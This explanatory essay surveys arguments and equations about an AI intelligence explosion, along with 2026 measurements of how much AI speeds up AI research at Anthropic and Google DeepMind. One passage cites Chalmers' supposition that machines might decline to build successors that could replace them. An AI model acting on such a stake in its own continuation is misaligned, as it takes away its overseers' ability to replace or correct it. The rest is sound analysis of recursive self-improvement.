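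Thorstad's second objection concerns bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays the same, the whole runs only ten times faster. Chip factories and power stations take time to build, and many experiments take time to run, however clever the designer is. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated an agent that always picked the most promising idea to test next. The agent needed about 900 units of time when tests were slow and about 9 when they were a hundred times faster. Luuk chose the testing times, so the simulation illustrates the bottleneck but does not measure how severe it is in practice.

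Yudkowsky accepts that such delays matter. He imagined AI researchers thinking a thousand times faster while their computers sped up much less, and guessed that progress might be only fifty times faster. Thorstad writes that one bottleneck "would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion", but his arithmetic shows only that it would slow one. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where tests can run at computer speed. Bottlenecks would therefore slow an explosion in software alone much less than one that needed new factories.

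Physical limits, by contrast, would mainly limit how far the explosion could go. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and that packing more of them together risks overheating. But human intelligence is unlikely to be near the limit that physics allows. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and its cells send signals far more slowly than electronic circuits do. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the maximum. Yudkowsky compares the limit to the heat of a supernova, which is finite but still far more than a person nearby could survive.

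### What extra computing power buys

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

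The straight line depends partly on the scale. Thompson and colleagues measured chess and Go with Elo ratings, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by about ten. Steady gains in Elo points therefore mean exponential gains in the odds of winning. Chalmers acknowledged that his own argument also depends on the scale. If it works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure.

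Thorstad invited his opponents to find a measure of performance that grows exponentially. In 2025 the evaluator METR offered one, called the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. But changing the scale can turn an exponential curve into a straight line, so the curve's shape does not settle the dispute. The argument depends on whether better systems make the next improvement come sooner. An explosion driven by hardware would slow if each improvement needed far more computing power than the last, but this would matter less if machines kept finding algorithms that got more out of the same chips.

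### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He wrote that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. He also noted that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. In his view, civilisation as a whole will eventually build superhuman AI, but no single AI will be able to build one greater than itself, just as no single person can.

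Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. If most human power comes from techne, a better brain alone may add little.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world has patterns, so some methods work much more widely than others. For example, a rule that learns from past tosses suits coins with any bias, while one that always gives heads a 73 percent chance suits only one kind of coin. A person can also spot a repeating sequence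 of heads, tails, tails.

He also denied that human geniuses show the limits of intelligence. He argued that all human brains have nearly the same design, and that the cleverest chimpanzee would not have proved that humans could never reach the Moon. His best example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed everything people had learned about Go after playing against itself for three days. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. AI research has no such complete simulator, so Chollet's point about the environment is stronger there.

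Chollet was right that AI would depend on human culture, since language models learned from what people wrote. But this dependence would prevent an intelligence explosion only if the machines were cut off from the world. As Chalmers told other critics who stressed embodiment and culture, engineers can give an AI a body and surround it with other intelligent systems. Needing human culture would slow a machine that could read, run experiments and work with millions of copies of itself, but wouldn't stop it.

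Chollet also claimed that self-improving systems make roughly linear progress in practice, because something always holds them back. Yudkowsky countered that the world economy has grown exponentially. That example refutes the general claim, but it doesn't show that AI would grow faster than the economy has. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, though he blamed human bureaucracy.

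### More than one kind of intelligence

Describing an intelligence explosion as a curve assumes that intelligence can be measured on a scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no such scale exists. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in an environment. Since there are many goals and many environments, a system can be excellent at some things and hopeless at others. Equally reasonable ways of weighting these abilities might give the same system very different scores. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside errors that few people would make.

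Chalmers had anticipated this objection and restated the argument without relying on the concept of intelligence. This version requires an ability that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability, and programming is a plausible example. Improving that ability must also improve others, such as scientific reasoning. If both conditions hold for programming, programming ability explodes and scientific reasoning improves with it, even if nobody can say how intelligent the system is overall.

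This answer supports an explosion in some abilities, but not necessarily in all of them. Chalmers admits that an ability to do science seems more likely to grow in this way than a capacity to be happy, and that people can't assume human abilities will go together in machines. Uneven abilities could also slow progress. If designing better AI depends on judging which experiments are worth running, for example, a system that is excellent at programming but poor at making those judgments would still have to wait for people to make them. Unevenness would therefore prevent an explosion only if machines stayed weak at something essential to AI design. Otherwise, it would limit which abilities grew explosively.

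### Capable machines without minds

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for answering questions in Chinese. People outside might think the person understood the language, but Searle argued that following rules is not understanding, whether a person does it or a computer running a program. Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could give sensible answers by looking them up in an enormous stored list, without being intelligent.

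Chalmers rejects Searle's and Block's conclusions, but his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on rejecting them. He defines intelligence for this purpose entirely by behaviour, and a system can design a better chip whether or not it understands anything. Searle's and Block's objections would therefore not stop, slow or limit the explosion. They matter much more to people who hope to live on as computer programs.

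Other philosophers have argued that machines could never match human behaviour, which would prevent the explosion. J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose based their case on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill does not come from following explicit rules. Chalmers replies that if the brain uses some other physical process, engineers could build machines that use it too. Today's AI systems don't mainly follow rules that programmers wrote, so Dreyfus's objection hardly applies to them.

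Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might decline to build successors that could replace them. Either decision could stop the intelligence explosion for as long as everyone kept to it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not try to prevent the research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build the machines first.

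## The mathematics of runaway self-improvement

Good argued that machines able to design better machines would cause an intelligence explosion. Equations make his argument more precise by specifying how much each improvement must add to the next, and how quickly. Depending on those quantities, a feedback loop can die out, grow steadily or reach infinity in a finite time. Only the last of these is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Few if any researchers expect a real machine to become infinitely capable, so the practical question is how far capability could rise before it meets a limit that the equations leave out.

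### When a loop reaches infinity

Let A stand for the capability of AI. The simplest model of the loop is

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the rate at which A grows, k sets the overall speed, and r measures how strongly present capability feeds back into growth. If r is 0, capability has no effect on growth, so A rises in a straight line. If r is 1, doubling A doubles its rate of growth.

The effect of r is easiest to see in the doubling times. Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a year:

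| r | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | no end |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | no end |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 41 months |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 24 months |

When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, though A still grows without limit. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant fraction, and the curve is a hyperbola like the one von Foerster's team fitted to world population. This curve reaches infinity at a finite date, but that date can be far off. With r at 1.001 and a first doubling of one year, it is more than 1,400 years away.

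Real feedback need not follow a power of A. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore lets the growth rate be any function f(A) that stays positive. Rising by a small amount dA takes a time of dA divided by the speed, f(A). Adding up all these small times, from the starting level A₀ to infinity, gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral converges to a finite number, A reaches infinity at time t*. Otherwise, it never does. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the integral equals 1. For f(A) = A, the integral is the logarithm of A, which has no upper limit, so exponential growth never reaches infinity.

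The case f(A) = A log A lies between these two. The integral of 1/f(A) is then the logarithm of the logarithm of A, which rises extremely slowly but also without limit. Growth of this kind eventually overtakes every exponential but has no singularity. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A is squared at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. This is Kurzweil's double exponential, and Ord found that Kurzweil had preferred it in 2003 because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. It could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn from one another.

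A slightly stronger feedback, A(log A)², does reach infinity in finite time. No measurement over a limited range of A could reliably distinguish it from the weaker one, because whether the integral converges depends on how the feedback behaves as A grows without limit.

The choice of scale matters less here than for deciding whether progress is exponential, because if A reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, its time horizon on that kind of task would be infinite, though it might still be poor at others.

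### Solomonoff's four years

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out an early model of such a loop. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI programs then take over the engineers' work. After one doubling the programs run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

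2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each doubling uses up half of the time remaining, so the whole infinite series ends at four years.

Solomonoff assumed that computing costs initially halve every four years. He defined c as the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, as a multiple of the human community. Money adds artificial scientists at a rate of dc/dt = Rx, where R is spending and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. The scientists speed up the growth of x in proportion to c, so costs halve every two years when the artificial community is as large as the human one.

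An R of 1 means spending enough each year, at the starting price, to buy the equivalent of the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that c would then reach infinity in 4.62 years, compared with 11.11 years at a tenth of the spending and 21.51 at a hundredth. Solving his equation exactly shortens each time by about a tenth of a year. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time to the singularity less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the loop rather than the money. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer hold. He thought a hundredfold larger scientific community was a realistic result of the 11-year case.

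### A minimum time for each round

In the simplified version, the fifteenth doubling would have to take about an hour. No one could design and manufacture a new generation of chips that quickly. Ord shows that such delays change the mathematics as well as the practical forecast.

In the equation dA/dt = f(A), every improvement starts helping immediately. In practice, AI development goes in rounds, such as training a new model and then using it for research. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Suppose f(A) = A², A starts at 1, and the unit of time is three months. With continuous feedback, A reaches infinity after three months. But if each round takes three months and adds A² only when it finishes, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after fifteen months, 3,263,442. In the fifth round alone, it doubles almost eleven times. Yet A stays finite at every later date, because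 only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for any f(A), however steep, as long as rounds can't get shorter than some minimum.

A singularity is possible only if the rounds shrink towards zero. Write Tₙ for the time that round n takes and ΔAₙ for the capability it adds. Ord's theorem says that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

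- The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzle about a runner who must cover infinitely many ever-shorter distances.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity. This is the boundlessness condition.

If the times taken by the rounds of self-improvement have a finite total and the gains in A do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date and carry A past every level. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds.

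Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the rounds take 1 month, then ½, then ⅓, and each one multiplies capability A by 2^A. Capability grows extremely fast, but the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, has no limit, so there is no singularity. Now suppose round n takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. Capability then becomes infinite after a little over 100 months, so the outcome depends mainly on how fast the rounds shorten.

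Ord doubts that rounds of self-improvement can shorten indefinitely. Replacing today's chip-making technology takes decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes it capable, and the gains would probably soon run out. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up while automation shortened the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds reached their minimum length, and finally level off.

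The theorem is a strong objection to predicting a date from an equation that reaches infinity in a finite time, but a weak objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good's argument requires machines to far surpass people, and a three-million-fold gain in fifteen months would achieve that. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerously fast.

### Toes, fish and the supply of ideas

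Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ measures the "stepping on toes" effect, in which people working at the same time duplicate or obstruct one another's work. If λ is ½, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β measures "fishing out", or how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate a fixed research staff can achieve halves each time technology doubles.

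With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, the power of A is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to the rising number of researchers. Under full automation, AI would supply the researchers. If A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, and total computing power stays fixed, then L rises in proportion to A. The power of A then becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the number of AI workers, not in their intelligence. He regards it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

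Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who reported the figures on chip researchers in their 2020 study, also examined the whole US economy. Research effort rose about 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2010s while productivity growth nearly halved, so research became about 41 times less productive. This is strong evidence that β is above zero, but an explosion depends on whether λ is larger than β.

The same study has evidence on both sides of that question. When technology grows at a steady rate, λ/β equals the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Chip density doubled about twenty times from the early 1970s to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so the ratio is near 5. For the economy as a whole, productivity grew much less than research effort did, so the ratio is well below 1. The figure for chips is also too high for a software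 explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bloom's team measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, while a software explosion would have to happen with roughly the same equipment.

For AI research itself, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the ratio in three subfields, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90 percent ranges span 0.38 to 3.2 overall, and two of the three include values below 1. Chan and colleagues average the results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as they assume, the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

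These averages don't fit well with Jones's reasoning. A λ of 1.40 means that extra researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, growth would be slightly slower than exponential and there would be no explosion. Changing only one estimate is artificial, because the two depend on each other, but it shows how close they are to the threshold. Computing power also grew quickly in the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of what looks like a return to research may be a return to bigger computers. But their figures mostly leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, so the true ratio could be higher.

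The workforce would also be far larger than any that economists have studied. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. If a researcher's day of work takes half a million tokens, that output matches the work of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats this jump in staff separately from whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

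Very large teams may also run out of ways to divide the work. Two factories that make the same product are twice as useful as one, but Trammell (2026) observes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams that make the same discovery are hardly more useful than one. An explosion would then depend partly on how quickly AI got better at splitting up research and combining the results.

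*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns these conditions into a more general test. Progress accelerates by itself only if a 1 percent improvement in technology, through all its effects, speeds up discoveries by more than 1 percent. The paper's rough calibration puts AI below that threshold for now, though the feedback loop appears to be strengthening. To reach it, a one-point rise on an index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive, and reports from engineers suggest about 9 percent. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) identifies the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the loop.

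### Can researchers replace computers?

AI research also needs computing power for experiments. If the supply is fixed, millions of automated researchers might have to queue for it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) describe this problem using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power.

Suppose labour and computing power count equally, and a laboratory gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more computers. Its effective research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is ½, it doesn't quite double, and even an infinite number of researchers would only double it.

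In Jones's notation, their conditions for a software explosion are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing power in research |
| σ below 1 | β < 0, so ideas would have to get easier to find |

When σ is above 1, computing power drops out of the condition, which is then the same as before. When σ equals 1, the condition is demanding. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, an explosion is possible only if the weight on computing power is below about 0.28. When σ is below 1, the condition is so strong that, if it held, human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible.

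To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and they measured how much more of it the companies used per employee in response. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means companies can easily substitute computing power for labour and vice versa.

But models also grew over that decade, and a result from a small experiment may not hold for a large model. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Experiments of that size became more expensive over the decade. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the company also runs more experiments.

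The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The paper also has no direct figures for research computing, so it assumes that this was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and the paper acknowledges that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

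If experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, more efficient algorithms would not remove the bottleneck, because the experiments would grow along with the models. To remove it, machines would have to become steadily better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but nobody knows how far this can go.

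### A blow-up date with error bars

If the shrinking doublings in Chan and colleagues' calculation continued forever, they would reach infinity after 19 months. In October 2026, Li and colleagues asked how uncertain such a date would be if improvements came at random times. In their model, each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor, and the average wait for the next one gets shorter as capability rises. An explosion still requires λ to be larger than β, but its date becomes a probability distribution whose spread depends on the size of the improvements.

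The table uses λ − β = 0.39 and an initial pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. Its last two columns show when an observer could tell that growth was accelerating.

| Each improvement multiplies capability by | Average blow-up date (months) | 5–95 percent range (months) | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average months left at detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
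| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

The date of the singularity is fairly predictable if self-improvement comes in many small steps, which average out, but very uncertain if it comes in a few large ones. With large steps, forecasts do not become more accurate relative to the time left as the date approaches. If each improvement doubles capability, the time left is always likely to be between about two and seven times the current expected doubling time, whether that is a year or a day.

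Not knowing λ/β adds much more uncertainty. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution that matches one of Ho and Whitfill's ranges, 0.727 to 2.094. Under this distribution, the ratio has a 74 percent chance of exceeding 1. If it does, the median wait is about 17 months, with a 15 percent chance of more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because ratios barely above 1 lead to extremely long waits.

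If each discovery takes a fixed time to start helping research, the model no longer gives a date at which capability becomes infinite, as Ord's theorem would suggest. With a three-month delay, capability in the smooth version of the model eventually squares about every six months but remains finite.

The detection figures assume an observer who knows the starting pace and exactly how acceleration would look, and who sees every improvement as it arrives. The observer decides once between steady and accelerating growth, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. If improvements are small, the observer detects acceleration after 6.6 months on average, with ten months left. If each improvement is a doubling, detection takes about 17 months, by which time progress is already ten times faster. A real observer sees model releases and published results instead, and would probably need longer.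 Li and colleagues do not offer these numbers as forecasts. The size of a single improvement is a free parameter in their model, so it is not known which row of the table is closest to real AI research.

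## Measuring whether AI speeds up its own development

In 2026, several AI industry leaders said that the singularity had begun or was close. They used the word in different senses, and most of them run companies that gain when people believe AI is advancing fast. That year, researchers and AI companies also published detailed measurements of how much AI speeds up AI development. The growth equations depend on this quantity, which economists and philosophers mostly had to guess until recently.

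### Who said the singularity had begun

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was the most cautious. He said on 20 May, after Google's developer conference, that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". According to *AI singularity explained* (Shivam, 2026), he called current AI agents a dress rehearsal for the singularity. Elon Musk, whose companies also develop AI, wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July and gave no definition. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, had said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, but a machine can match people without improving itself.

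Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast released on 25 July that "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI could now improve itself, and added that the stock market had come to rely on heavy AI spending. Altman had been more careful in a June 2025 essay, where he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said this was different from an AI system rewriting its own code without human help.

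Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most detailed case. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, reprinted in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he told economists and bankers that "The singularity is here". He quoted Vinge and used the word for a period when AI makes science and technology move too fast for people to keep up easily. As evidence, he cited AI's coding, its solutions to old mathematical problems, and its use in designing viruses and drugs and running laboratory equipment. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public the following month. Clark acknowledged that he was both describing AI's progress and helping to cause it.

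The passage Clark quoted from Vinge begins "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Clark's examples show AI contributing to progress in several fields, which is less than driving it. His most important claim, that science as a whole will speed up, is a forecast for the coming years.

Most of the researchers *Business Insider* asked about Altman's remark rejected it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed it, because Altman had said a month earlier that AI might not do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research until March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, since current systems do not keep learning after training. He also compared the singularity to falling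 into a black hole, where a traveller may not notice crossing the event horizon. The economist Ajay Agrawal objected that AI systems "do not want anything". James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman and cited a July security incident involving OpenAI's models.

Russell's reply is the strongest because he holds Altman to a claim that people can check. Agrawal's is weaker because Good's argument needs machines that are better at designing machines, and they could be better at it while pursuing goals that people give them.

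### Time horizons

METR bases its time horizons mostly on software tasks. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the time horizon of Anthropic's models rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on a new set of longer tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold rise in a year. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks whose answers could be checked.

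Such figures are imprecise because METR has few very long tasks, and timing people on them is expensive. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon. A model also still fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon.

The choice of tasks may matter more than the statistics. In *Against the METR graph*, published in January 2026, Witkin pointed out that a computer could score every task in the original set, that none involved working with other agents, and that few penalized mistakes. He also argued that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He found much shorter horizons on real work, and at OpenAI the horizon for 80 percent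 success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is good evidence against reading "27 hours" as three or four days of an employee's ordinary work. Naam's figures also rise, however, so it doesn't show that models have stopped improving.

Even a perfect measure of time horizon would not explain why models improve. The research group Epoch AI found that AI capabilities had accelerated on three of four measures. It linked the change to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. The gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model for getting it right. Human researchers came up with reasoning models, so AI capabilities could have accelerated in this way without AI contributing to its own development.

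### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most figures on AI's share of AI development. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude graded the attempts. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic released these figures days after it filed to sell shares.

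In one study of research skills, Anthropic had several Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

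To test research judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked models to suggest the next step. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model, Mythos Preview, to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Models that often do better when researchers go wrong are useful assistants, but these results do not show that they could replace researchers.

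According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision by August 2026, up from almost none at the start of the year.

### From more code to faster progress

Several of the available figures express AI's help to Anthropic as a multiple:

| Measure | Multiple | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program after Claude rewrote it | 52 | April 2026 |
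| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 | Spring 2026 |
| Research staff's own estimate of their output, compared with having no AI | 4 | March 2026 |
| Growth of the models' benchmark scores, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 | Since October 2025 |

The multiples are smaller for measures closer to overall progress. The first comes from a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score, and Anthropic warns that its size depends on how inefficient the starting program was. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times as fast. The second is based on lines of code, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 small fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

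The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 employees. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued in April that people could easily misread it. If AI made all of an employee's work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, the company would gain as much as if each employee worked four hours for every hour they work now. The essay called a gain that large very unlikely. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR objected to the small sample and the wording, and noted that people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), some employees were reporting in informal polls by October that AI made them up to twelve times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence.

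Arithmetic explains much of the gap. If AI makes people four times as fast at one part of their work, their overall speed doubles only if that part used to take two-thirds of their time. If it took one-third, they get about a third more done. Coding is only one part of AI research. Epoch AI listed more than sixty research tasks in six categories and rated how far AI automates each. Anthropic has already seen code review become a bottleneck, because its staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Even researchers who work twice as fast may not make progress twice as fast, since they still have to wait for experiments to run.

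In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code but had not significantly accelerated the laboratory's progress. The laboratory's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and investment. According to FutureSearch, the model's documentation lists the company's warning levels for automated and accelerated AI research as not reached.

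However, in an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements are partly compatible. If ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort each year to keep the same pace, and AI could supply that effort without an index showing any acceleration. But crediting AI fits poorly with the October explanation for Argon. Kavukcuoglu also has a product to sell, so the measured index is better evidence than the interview.

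### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

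The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks and includes models Anthropic had not released. Since October 2025, scores on this index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If both estimates are right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without the added help from AI.

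The result depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried, and 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. The latter figure may be lower because Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but for a different reason. He points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a single jump in ability, which would make the trend after October 2025 look steeper.

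Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to copy it, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. That may be a good reason, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point.

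METR said its estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, because Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, or because people deserve more of the credit. It could also be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again and because the index has sometimes understated gains in practical work. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

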